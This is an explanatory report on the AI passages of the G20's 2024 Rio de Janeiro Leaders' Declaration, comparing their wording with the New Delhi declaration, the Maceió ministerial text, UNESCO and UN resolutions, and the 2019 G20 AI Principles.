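# The G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration of 2024 on AI governance

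## The G20 and its agreements on AI before 2024

On 18 November 2024 the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of the world's large economies, adopted a joint declaration in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's presidency. The G20's Rio declaration (2024) has 85 paragraphs. Paragraphs 77 to 79 form a section on artificial intelligence (AI), and paragraphs 28 and 29 touch on AI and copyright and on false information online. Much of the AI section repeats sentences the leaders had agreed in New Delhi a year earlier. The leaders also reaffirm two older texts in that section, one from 2019 and one from 2021.

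### Members and presidency

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of state and government have taken part since 2008. Nineteen countries are members. Six are in Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Australia), five in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina) and four in western Europe (Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy). The others are Russia, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The European Union is also a member, as is the African Union, which joined in 2023 and is the only member added since the G20 began. According to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), the members account for 85 percent of world output and about two-thirds of world population.

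The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent staff. Each year one member holds the presidency, chairs the meetings and hosts the summit. The presidency rotates among five regional groups of countries under rules that the leaders agreed at Cannes in 2011. India held it in 2023, Brazil in 2024, South Africa in 2025 and the United States in 2026. The previous, current and next hosts form a "troika", which is supposed to keep work going from one year to the next. However, in a survey for the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), fewer than half of the members agreed that the troika had been effective in following up old commitments.

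The host proposes the year's priorities in consultation with the other members, can set up temporary task forces, and decides which outsiders to invite. As host for 2026, the United States has used this freedom to shrink the summit. By CFR's count, forty-two countries sent delegations to the Johannesburg summit of 2025. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States did not invite the heads of those three organizations to the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026. Its list also leaves out South Africa, a full member, and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). AI therefore has no fixed place in the G20, and how much attention it gets depends on which country is hosting.

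### From working group to leaders

G20 negotiations run in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks handle the finance track. In the sherpa track, the leaders' personal representatives, known as "sherpas", oversee talks on everything else, including health, trade, climate, employment and the digital economy. By 2025 the sherpa track had 15 working groups and the finance track had six.

The Digital Economy Working Group is the main G20 body dealing with AI. Leaders first took up the internet economy at Antalya in 2015, China convened a task force on the digital economy in 2016, and the task force became a standing working group under Italy's presidency in 2021. Officials from the members' ministries meet there several times a year to negotiate a text, with guest countries and international organisations also attending. Their ministers then meet and adopt the text as a ministerial declaration.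 The sherpas draw on the ministerial texts when they negotiate the leaders' declaration. G20 Brasil (2024), the Brazilian presidency's website, described that year's ministerial declarations and background notes as the basis for the leaders' text, and in 2023 India annexed a long list of such documents to its leaders' declaration. A sentence on AI in a leaders' declaration usually derives from a longer passage at ministerial level, and comparing the two helps show what the leaders chose to keep.

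The G20 works by consensus at each of these stages, so any member can block a phrase until the others drop or weaken it. Climate policy offers clear examples. In 2021, an attempt by environment ministers to phase out coal and fossil fuel subsidies failed when China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia objected. The leaders agreed that year to stop public financing for most new coal plants abroad, but they left out coal use at home. Two years later in New Delhi, they called for a "phasedown" of coal, though others had wanted a "phaseout", as CFR recounts.

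Disagreement also shows in the choice of verbs. Leaders who fully back a document tend to "endorse" or "welcome" it, while "take note of" does little more than acknowledge it. In New Delhi, they welcomed a framework for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) but only took note of India's proposal for an alliance to fund and teach its use. Phrases such as "voluntary" or "in line with national circumstances" similarly let a reluctant government accept a sentence without changing anything. Drafts normally stay confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell which government asked for which qualifier.

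### The legal weight of a declaration

A leaders' declaration is a political promise without the force of international law. Parliaments do not ratify it, and no court or secretariat can act against a member that ignores it. The G20's rules about itself are not binding either. Members agreed at Seoul in 2010 to invite no more than five guest countries to a summit, but hosts have not always kept to that limit. In New Delhi the leaders restated that all members take part "on an equal footing in all its events including Summits", but three years later the United States left South Africa off its invitation list.

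Still, declarations have had consequences. In 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, and in 2021 it agreed on a global minimum corporate tax. In both cases, governments and other institutions had to make the binding rules themselves. More commonly, a declaration affects the next negotiation. Once twenty-one members have accepted a phrase, a diplomat can propose it elsewhere as agreed language, and a government that wants to reopen it has to explain why. National ministries can also cite it to justify a policy at home.

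The members disagree about whether this is enough. In the survey for the South African G20 Presidency's review, 35 percent of them judged the G20 ineffective at carrying out what it had already agreed. Several asked for closer monitoring. Others replied that members reach consensus because nothing they sign is binding, and that stricter monitoring would endanger that consensus. This argument has some merit, and it also means that broad agreement on a G20 text is weak evidence of what any government intends to do.

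### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

G20 trade and digital economy ministers reached the group's first agreement on AI at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. The G20 leaders welcomed it at their Osaka summit later that month. The G20 AI Principles (2019) state in a footnote that they draw on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies that had adopted its own Recommendation on AI the month before. Through the G20, the OECD's wording gained the support of non-member governments, including China, India and Russia.

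The first part of the document contains five principles. Most of them concern "AI actors", roughly the organisations and people that build, deploy or operate AI systems.

1. *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* Those with a stake in AI should aim at outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as greater creativity, smaller inequalities and a protected environment.
2. *Human-centered values and fairness.* AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as the capacity for a human being to decide.
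3. *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and those whom a decision harms should get enough plain information to challenge it.
4. *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks continuously.
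5. *Accountability.* AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

All five principles use the verb "should", and four of them add some version of the same qualifier, that the duty must suit the context and be consistent with the state of the art. The first principle has no such qualifier and is also the vaguest. The ministers did not define terms such as "democratic values", which presumably helped governments as different as Canada and Saudi Arabia to accept the principles.

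The second part contains five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in research and open datasets, foster the infrastructure that AI needs, let developers test systems in controlled settings, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and on ways to measure AI's development. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, so the ministers backed the part addressed mainly to AI developers and users more firmly than the part addressed to governments.

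A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency in 2020, the digital ministers supported both parts, and each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces their declaration, which also noted a list of examples of national policies. This went further than "takes note", though each government remained free to choose its priorities.

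In the 2025 survey, which 20 of the 21 G20 members answered, 75 percent of respondents called the principles a milestone. Two said that the principles, along with a Japanese concept for cross-border data flows, had influenced national policies. The governments were assessing their own work, and some may have had effects in mind that they did not report. But on this evidence, the principles have mattered more as a common reference than as a cause of legislation.

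### The UNESCO Recommendation of 2021

The second older text comes from outside the G20. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021, and they too apply it "on a voluntary basis". It is much longer than the G20's principles, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender, culture and the environment. It proposes ethical impact assessments and gives particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, which the member states considered underrepresented in debates on AI ethics. It also goes further on specific uses, with a provision that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that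 agreed to this were known to use AI for surveillance. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the text. It left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and will leave again at the end of December 2026, according to Scripps News' *US leaving UN cultural agency UNESCO 2 years after rejoining*.

### The New Delhi paragraph of September 2023

The G20 modeled the Rio declaration's text on AI directly on its New Delhi declaration, issued under India's presidency. Paragraph 61 of the New Delhi declaration is titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All" and has four sentences and three sub-points.

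In an entirely optimistic opening sentence, the leaders write that AI's rapid progress "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy". In the second, they state their aim that AI should serve "the public good" and help to solve problems in a responsible, inclusive and "human-centric" way, while people's rights and safety are protected.

The third sentence lists eleven matters that "must be addressed" to ensure that people develop, deploy and use AI responsibly. Ten of them are human rights, fairness, ethics, biases, transparency and explainability, accountability, human oversight, safety, privacy, and data protection. Most of these have a counterpart in the 2019 principles. The remaining item, regulation, differs from the others because it is a tool of governments, whereas the rest are qualities to secure or faults to remove. The leaders do not indicate whether they want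 more regulation or less. They also do not specify who must address the eleven matters, which makes the commitment much weaker.

In the fourth sentence, the leaders undertake to encourage cooperation between countries and to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI", so as to unlock AI's potential, spread its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. They specify no forum, date or outcome for these discussions.

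The three sub-points contain what commitments there are:

- The leaders reaffirm the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI in the digital economy.
- They "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account.
- They will promote responsible AI for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that the UN set for 2030.

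The slash in "regulatory/governance" looks like a compromise between governments that want binding AI laws and those that prefer voluntary standards. The leaders undertake to maximise the benefits of AI but only to take account of its risks. Brazil's presidency had room to add to the paragraph, which does not mention the UN as a place to negotiate on AI, the UNESCO Recommendation, workers, or help for developing countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI at all.

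### Brazil's priorities for 2024

Brazil chose the motto "Building a just world and a sustainable planet" for its 2024 G20 presidency and set three priorities: social inclusion, centred on fighting hunger and poverty; sustainable development, together with climate action and the energy transition; and reform of global governance institutions. AI does not appear in any of them. The digital ministers treated AI as a separate topic and adopted a declaration at Maceió in September 2024, but the sherpas had to fit AI under one of the three priorities in the leaders' text.

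The Rio declaration covers AI under the third of Brazil's G20 priorities, the reform of global governance institutions. That section begins with the UN and the Security Council, moves on to the development banks, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, and ends with three paragraphs on AI. The 2023 New Delhi declaration gave the multilateral institutions their own chapter and covered AI in the next one, on technology, after crypto-assets and central bank digital currencies.

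Between 2023 and 2024, the G20 moved AI from a chapter about technology to one about who takes part in making international rules. This suited the Brazilian presidency, whose main complaint about international institutions was that developing countries have too little say in them. However, the passages on copyright and online information stayed under social inclusion, and the headings in a G20 declaration do not commit members to anything.

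## The ministerial agreements of 2024, chiefly at Maceió

AI was one of four topics on the Digital Economy Working Group's agenda, along with internet access, digital government and the integrity of online information, though it was not among Brazil's three priorities for the year. Officials discussed AI and social equity at a side event in Brasília in April, met in São Luís in June, and agreed on a text in Maceió in the second week of September. Their ministers adopted it there on the 13th as the G20's Maceió declaration (2024). Paragraphs 17 to 23 cover AI, and paragraphs 12 to 15 online information, including AI's effects on it.

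### The São Luís statement

Every year, networks known as "engagement groups" send recommendations to the G20, each on behalf of a part of society, such as business or science. In 2024 four of them, for civil society, labour, think tanks and women, issued a joint statement on AI, hoping it would have more influence. They laid the groundwork at a think-tank summit in São Luís and published the statement on 10 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data Privacy Brasil helped organise the summit.

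The G20 engagement groups' *São Luís Declaration* proposes a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The groups asked the G20 to support the UN's advisory body on AI in creating the panel. They wanted it based in a country in the Global South, arguing that power over AI is unequally distributed. They did not say who would fund the panel or choose its scientists, which would probably matter more than its location.

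They also made demands of governments and companies:

- Companies should report what their advanced models can and cannot do, and should have to publish human rights assessments for high-risk uses. Researchers and outside auditors should have access to data.
- Governments should combine rules based on risk with rules based on rights, so that people can contest automated decisions. They should also consider limiting uses of AI that severely endanger human rights.
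- Workers should have collective bargaining, a part in making AI policy, and shorter hours without a pay cut. The people who label training data should receive fair pay.
- Development aid should help poorer countries take part in AI.
- Governments should reform intellectual property law, because trade secrets stifle innovation and make AI systems hard to explain.

The groups released their statement late, a day before the Brazilian presidency announced that officials had already reached consensus on the ministers' text. The groups had been working on their position since June, so they may have influenced the talks earlier, but few of their more demanding requests appear in the text. In paragraph 25 the ministers "take note" of the engagement groups' efforts and name six of the groups, but not the labour group.

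### Two UN resolutions and a borrowed phrase

The ministers took much of their wording from the first of two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly had adopted earlier in 2024. The United States introduced that resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, including Brazil and twelve other G20 countries but not China, India or Russia. By the time it was adopted, more than 120 states besides the United States backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

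China introduced the other resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. China and Indonesia were the only G20 countries among the first co-sponsors listed in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). The number of co-sponsors later passed 140, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

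Both resolutions aim to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and both leave out military uses. The March resolution has more on safeguards, such as testing systems before release and letting users report faults. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The July resolution is mostly about help for developing countries, including training, research laboratories and more financing.

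The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in both resolutions. In October 2023 the United States had used it in the title of a presidential order on AI, and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in guiding principles for AI developers. The American diplomats who drafted the March resolution probably took it from these documents. The March resolution explains that such systems are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development and responsible, and that they respect human rights and international law. The July resolution has a shorter list, without privacy, sustainable development or responsibility. Neither resolution contains a test that an engineer or a regulator could apply to a particular system. The G20 ministers used the phrase at Maceió without defining it.

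### What the ministers agreed on AI

The ministers open paragraph 17 by saying that AI "may act as a catalyst" for growth and sustainable development if people use it responsibly. They reaffirm the G20 AI Principles, as well as the UNESCO Recommendation, which the leaders had not mentioned in New Delhi. In paragraph 18 they acknowledge the two UN resolutions together, to avoid favoring either Washington or Beijing. They also look forward to the report of the UN advisory body, but do not mention a scientific panel.

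In New Delhi the leaders had promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". The ministers' main policy commitment, in paragraph 19, is to approaches that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". Under a risk-based approach, rules become stricter as the possible harm grows, so a system that helps decide welfare claims would face more checks than a spam filter. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024), a report that Brazil prepared for the ministers, describes this approach as a point of convergence between the European Union's AI Act, a Canadian bill and the American presidential order, and adds that Brazil was working on a similar law.

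"Development-oriented" reflects the interests of poorer countries, and "innovation-friendly" is a softer form of the New Delhi idea. The ministers replaced the word "regulatory" with "policy and governance approaches". These approaches should be consistent with "applicable legal frameworks" on security, privacy, human rights and intellectual property, so a government with a weak privacy law can meet the commitment by following that law.

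In paragraph 20, on bias, the ministers note that AI systems often have a global reach and say they should "seek to reflect" many linguistic, sociocultural, racial and geographical contexts by using varied and representative datasets. Renata Mielli, an adviser at Brazil's science ministry, explained the reasoning in G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation...* (2024), saying that only a few countries develop the technology, although people use it everywhere. The ministers do not assign anyone to collect the missing data. The British government's web copy of the G20 declaration (2024) omits paragraph 20, apparently by mistake, and also lacks the annexes.

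In paragraph 21, which contains the offer to developing countries, the ministers note "with concern" that AI could widen digital divides. They call for joint research, cooperation on capacity building, and transfers of technology and knowledge that are "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". They want all countries to be able to develop technical expertise, use data and computing power, and benefit from open-source technology. Several clauses come almost word for word from the March resolution, but the Assembly had asked only for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The ministers added "voluntary", which gives the companies and governments that own the technology a second ground for refusing. They also left out financing for developing countries, which both UN resolutions mention.

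The last two paragraphs mostly describe work already done. The ministers encourage further exchange on the use of AI in different sectors and recall the April event in Brasília.

Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, saw the declaration as a step towards "a global understanding in the regulation of AI", according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. That seems generous, since the ministers avoid the word "regulation" and set no common rule. On unequal access to AI, though, the declaration goes well beyond the New Delhi paragraph.

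Paragraphs 17 to 23 do not mention workers. The G20's labour and employment ministers had discussed AI's effects on them in Fortaleza in July 2024. The ministers recognised that AI offers workers opportunities but also poses risks to their rights, and they favoured consulting workers when employers introduce new technology.

### The readiness toolkit and annex 4

Brazil also gave the ministers a survey of what governments were doing about AI. Brazil's science ministry and UNESCO produced the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), with technical help from the Brazilian Network Information Center. It consists of a questionnaire, adapted from one that UNESCO uses to assess countries' readiness for AI, and a report on the answers. The questions cover national policy, infrastructure, research and education, law, social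 and cultural effects, and the workforce. Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries replied. The team added figures from bodies such as the OECD and the World Bank but did not rank the countries.

Of the 17 members, 15 had a national AI strategy and two were preparing one. Fifteen had issued ethical guidelines, and 11 planned to carry out the UNESCO Recommendation. The differences in infrastructure were much larger. The directory that the team used listed 2,626 data centres in the United States, 353 in the second-placed United Kingdom, and 24 in Saudi Arabia. It listed only 176 in China, fewer than in Australia, so it probably misses many Chinese sites. Fixed broadband subscriptions ranged from 48.6 per 100 inhabitants in France to 2.4 in India.

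The team also asked what governments wanted from international cooperation. The governments' most common priority was aligning standards and safety frameworks, followed by assistance to developing countries. They mentioned sharing AI knowledge and technology on open-source terms least often. The praise for open source in paragraph 21 therefore looks more like wording that nobody opposed than a plan.

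Annex 4 of the declaration, on the resources that countries need to develop and use AI, is a short version of the same material. The ministers "welcome" the annex, whereas they merely record that Brazil presented the toolkit. A comparison shows how much blunter the presidency could be when it did not need everyone's consent:

| Subject | Toolkit | Annex 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the resources | A few large companies and countries lead | "Not all countries have access" to them |
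| Main gaps | Data centres, cloud services and computing capacity | Use of "relevant AI resources for sustainable development" |
| Recommendation on cooperation | Set guidelines and compatible frameworks, with a "harmonized approach to AI ethics" | Exchange views on policies, with a view to compatible frameworks |
| Recommendation on capacity | Invest, support poorer countries, and ensure fair access to datasets and computing power | Invest, support poorer countries, and "enhance AI-related resources" |
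| Recommendation on governance | Regulate to ensure "digital and AI autonomy" | Adopt flexible, innovation-friendly frameworks for "digital and AI empowerment" |

The change from "autonomy" to "empowerment" matters most. In the toolkit, AI autonomy means a country's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and businesses, and to decide independently how to regulate it. Pursuing autonomy could justify favouring domestic suppliers or keeping data in the country, which would disadvantage foreign technology companies, whereas "empowerment" does not commit anyone to any of this. Other findings remained unchanged, including that few members can say how much they spend on AI research.

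The report on public services is based on a separate questionnaire, which 17 G20 members and six guest countries answered. Only the African Union reported no use of AI. Eighteen respondents gave examples of AI making internal operations more efficient, and 15 used it in public order and safety. The French tax authorities, for instance, were testing software that finds undeclared swimming pools in satellite images. Only ten respondents had a strategy specifically for AI in the public sector, and nine addressed its possible effects on marginalised groups, Indigenous people and people on low incomes. The governments described their own projects, and the G20 Digital Economy Working Group did not evaluate whether they worked.

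In a news release, UNESCO (2024) praised the ministers' AI chapter as progress in ethical governance. UNESCO had co-written both reports, so its assessment was not independent.

### AI and online information

According to the Brazilian presidency, the Maceió declaration was the first in which G20 ministers dealt with disinformation. João Brant, the Brazilian government's secretary for digital policy, told G20 Brasil that putting the problem at the center of the discussion was already a milestone.

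In paragraph 12 the ministers state that AI and other new technologies have dramatically affected the speed, scale and reach of false information and hate speech, and that economic incentives worsen the problem. They want online platforms to be transparent and responsible "in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks". Their aim, in paragraph 13, is "information integrity", which they understand as the result of an information system that provides reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information. They do not say who judges accuracy, so a government that censors its press could accept this definition as easily as one that does not. The ministers do, however, refer to human rights and, in annex 3, to freedom of expression.

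Paragraph 15 has the most detail on AI. In it, the ministers say that systems that personalise, moderate or generate content "should be ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable", with human oversight. "Auditable" means that outsiders can check the system, which is more than the ministers ask of AI in paragraphs 17 to 23. They also believe that tools for authenticating content and tracing its origin, such as labels and digital watermarks, "may help" people recognise AI-generated material.

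Annex 3 lists possible measures for governments, from teaching media literacy to supporting news producers. One is to support independent researchers' access to data from platforms and AI systems, while protecting privacy and trade secrets. The São Luís statement contains a similar request. On legislation, the ministers allow for "regulatory, co-regulatory and self-regulatory measures", so a member could follow the annex either by passing a strict platform law or by leaving the matter to the companies.

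### The United Nations after Maceió

On 19 September 2024, six days after the ministers met, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a network for capacity building and a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and data.

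Less than two weeks after the four engagement groups published the São Luís statement, governments took up part of it. On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future in New York, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They agreed to set up the scientific panel the groups had sought and a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN, and left the details to later negotiations. They agreed that the panel's membership should be geographically balanced, but not that the panel should be based in the Global South. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

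## What the leaders agreed on AI in Rio, paragraph by paragraph

The leaders adopted the Rio declaration on 18 November 2024, the first day of their summit. Renata Mielli, who had negotiated the AI text for Brazil at Maceió, had hoped they would refer to the digital ministers' declaration from that meeting, according to the Associated Press' *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*. The leaders neither name nor endorse the Maceió declaration, although they endorse a ministerial declaration on international tax cooperation in paragraph 19. They therefore give explicit backing only to the passages they copied from the Maceió declaration, rather than to everything the ministers had agreed. Mielli also told the news agency that China and the United States were among the countries with disagreements over the AI text, but she gave no details, so any explanation for the omission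 is a guess.

### Paragraph 77: the general commitments

The leaders took the first three of paragraph 77's nine sentences from the New Delhi declaration, with small changes. AI should now serve "good and all" rather than "the public good", and the aim is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI rather than "responsible" AI. The leaders also added data governance, which roughly means rules on who may collect, hold and share data, to the list of eleven matters that "must be addressed".

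"Must" is the strongest verb in the AI section, but as in New Delhi, the leaders do not say who must act. The new aim also makes the sentence partly circular, because safety is both part of the goal and one of the twelve matters to address to reach it. The leaders do not define when a system counts as safe.

In the fourth sentence, the leaders "recognize the need" to use the opportunities of AI, including generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), while staying "mindful of its challenges". This is a statement of opinion and commits nobody to anything. Generative AI is the only kind of AI they single out.

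In the fifth sentence, on rules, the leaders made a weaker promise than in New Delhi, but of a somewhat more cautious policy. They had said in New Delhi that they "will pursue" a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach, and in Rio they said they "will seek to promote" one. The new wording no longer requires governments to adopt the approach at home, only to try to encourage it. The approach should now "limit risks" rather than only take them into account, and the leaders no longer mention maximising benefits.

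The leaders did not keep the word "risk-based" from the Maceió declaration. This is probably the paragraph's most important loss for anyone who writes AI rules, because a risk-based approach gives regulators a starting point that "limit risks" does not.

The C20 (2024), the engagement group for civil society, responded three days later. It welcomed the call for international governance of AI but worried about the term "pro-innovation" and asked for "robust and firm regulation both globally and domestically". The worry is reasonable because the leaders kept the ambiguous "regulatory/governance", although "pro-innovation" was already a year old and they had just made the sentence around it more cautious. The C20 also credited the leaders with a commitment to assign liability for harms, which they did not make. The closest they came was including "accountability" in the list of twelve.

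On international governance the leaders "will work together to promote" cooperation and further discussions, exactly as in New Delhi. In Rio they added that they recognize the need to include "the voices of developed and developing countries", a mild version of Brazil's main complaint about global institutions. In paragraph 71, on the development banks and other financial institutions, the leaders call for more representation of developing countries "in decision-making". The AI clause mentions only their voices and doesn't provide for any decisions they could take part in.

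In the sentence on capacity building, the leaders "call for the promotion of" cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, but they don't offer help themselves or say whom they are asking. They also "welcome international initiatives" without naming any. The G20 ministers at Maceió had been more specific about what developing countries lack, mentioning data, computing power and open-source technology. The leaders left all of this out, along with the ministers' request that AI systems draw on varied and representative datasets. Paragraph 30 does mention technology transfer, but for research in general and with the same two conditions as at Maceió.

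Finally, the leaders reaffirm the G20 AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. The reference to the Recommendation is new since New Delhi. It arguably brings in the most specific content of the paragraph, a provision against social scoring and mass surveillance, although the leaders do not repeat that provision in the declaration.

| Subject | New Delhi, 2023 | Maceió, 2024 | Rio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
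| The AI they want | "Responsible" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Approach to rules | "Will pursue" a "pro-innovation" approach | "Committing to" approaches that are "risk-based" and "innovation-friendly" | "Will seek to promote" a "pro-innovation" approach |
| Risks | "Takes into account the risks" | "Mitigate risks" | "Limit risks" |
| Bias and data | "Biases" and "data protection" must be addressed | Systems should use "varied and representative datasets" | As in New Delhi, plus "data governance" |
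| Help for developing countries | Not in the AI paragraph | Capacity building, joint research, voluntary technology transfer, computing power, open source | Capacity building and unnamed "international initiatives" |
| United Nations | Not in the AI paragraph, apart from its development goals | Two General Assembly resolutions and the advisory body's report | Its role "alongside other existing fora" |

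### The United Nations "alongside other existing fora"

In the seventh sentence of paragraph 77, the leaders "recognize the role of the United Nations, alongside other existing fora", in promoting international cooperation on AI, including for sustainable development. Governments can read this sentence in opposite ways more easily than any other.

A government that wants the UN to lead on AI can point out that the leaders gave it no role in their New Delhi paragraph, and that it is the only forum they name in Rio. They also placed the AI paragraphs in a chapter that begins with the UN and its reform. But a government that wants to limit the UN's role can cite the same sentence that names it. There, "alongside" makes the UN one forum among several, and its role is to promote cooperation. The leaders mention "international governance for AI" only in the previous sentence, which names no forum.

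Other paragraphs of the declaration favour this narrower reading. When the leaders agree that an institution should lead on a subject, they say so. They reiterate the World Health Organization's "central coordinating role" in health, place the International Monetary Fund "at the center" of the financial safety net, and want a trading system with the World Trade Organization "at its core". They wrote nothing like this about the UN and AI. The AI section also doesn't mention the General Assembly's two resolutions or the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted eight weeks earlier.

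The main governments' statements at the time point in the same direction, though less clearly. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, had come closest to asking for a leading UN role. He told the G7 summit in June that the world needed intergovernmental governance of AI in which all states have a seat (Verdélio, 2024), and it is hard to see which existing forum other than the UN could offer that. In Rio he was vaguer. He told the session on global governance that accepting a multipolar world was key to governing AI, and that the answer to the crisis of multilateralism was "more multilateralism" (speech published by Brazil's foreign ministry, the Ministério das Relações Exteriores). He spoke at length about the UN and proposed a conference to revise its Charter, but he did not connect the UN with AI.

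In the same session, China's president, Xi (2024), said in *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* that AI must not be "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He cited the UN resolution on capacity building that China had introduced and a declaration it had issued at its AI conference in Shanghai. However, he wanted the G20's digital ministers to play "a leading role" in making rules in emerging areas, so China was evidently happy to use the UN for capacity building and the G20 for rule-making.

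The White House's *Continuing a Legacy of Leadership at the G20* (2024), a fact sheet from the day after the declaration, lists only American instruments in its entry on AI: President Biden's executive order of 2023, a playbook on AI in global development and a research agenda. The entry does not mention the UN, which fits the idea that Washington preferred to keep its options open. This is thin evidence, because the entry is two sentences long and was meant to praise Biden, and because the United States had itself introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI that March.

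So none of the three governments used the summit to ask that the UN be the main forum for governing AI, and the wording does not give it that role. The clause rules out only the view that the UN should have no role in governing AI. It is not publicly known who asked for the words "alongside other existing fora".

### Paragraphs 78 and 79: AI at work and a possible task force

Paragraph 78 is mostly about workers, and much of it comes from the labour ministers' talks in Fortaleza. The leaders acknowledge that AI may benefit workers a good deal, but also raises ethical questions and could harm workers' rights and well-being. They say it is necessary to bridge digital divides and to halve the digital gender divide by 2030. That is the only date in the AI section, and the target repeats a New Delhi promise about access to digital technology in general. The leaders also "agree to advocate and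 promote" responsible AI for education, health and women's empowerment, which is narrower than the New Delhi promise to use it for all the Sustainable Development Goals.

In paragraph 78, the leaders "encourage enterprises to engage in social dialogue and other forms of consultation" when they introduce technology at work. They reason that technology works best in a workplace when employers listen to the people who use it. This falls well short of the collective bargaining that the engagement groups had asked for in the São Luís statement. The leaders commit to promoting collective bargaining as a general labour policy in paragraph 31, but an employer who brings in an AI system could satisfy paragraph 78 with a staff survey.

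The last sentence is the most concrete one on AI in the declaration. The leaders "welcome the decision" of their labour ministers to establish guidelines for the safe, secure and trustworthy use of AI at work. This identifies a specific product and who is responsible for it, but sets no deadline.

Trade unions may deserve some credit for this. In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Brazilian presidency's website, Blanchet (2024) argues that the labour engagement group and G20 Social, a large civil society gathering, directly influenced the text. The labour group did push to protect workers' rights, and the text includes consulting workers. But Blanchet does not compare drafts, which would be the way to show influence. Blanchet also overstates the result, saying that proposals for guidelines were "incorporated into the Declaration's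 text", when the leaders only welcomed a decision to write some. The article also credits the groups with references to a Mercosur human rights declaration and to climate disinformation, but the Declaration contains neither.

In paragraph 79 the leaders "look forward to" further work by the Digital Economy Working Group, and to discussions "in a High-Level Initiative/Task-Force on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation" under South Africa's presidency. The slash left South Africa to choose between a task force, which normally has members, meetings and a mandate, and an initiative, which can have none of these. As the next host, South Africa could set up task forces anyway.

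Some accounts overstated this sentence. In *President Lula's Speech At The Closing Session Of The G20 Summit*, Lula said that the G20 had "decided to establish a task force on the governance of artificial intelligence". The leaders had not decided to establish anything, and the proposed subject was AI and innovation rather than AI governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*, an otherwise neutral summary, says the leaders praised the efforts of a task force that did not yet exist. The Brazilian government was more modest in a fact sheet on its presidency, which does not include the task force among its three main results: the alliance against hunger, the mobilisation on climate change and the call to reform global governance.

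### What the AI section leaves out

The leaders do not mention severe risks from the most advanced AI models, such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control. "Safety", "limit risks" and "appropriate human oversight" are broad enough to cover these risks, but also broad enough that a government worried only about faulty chatbots could readily sign.

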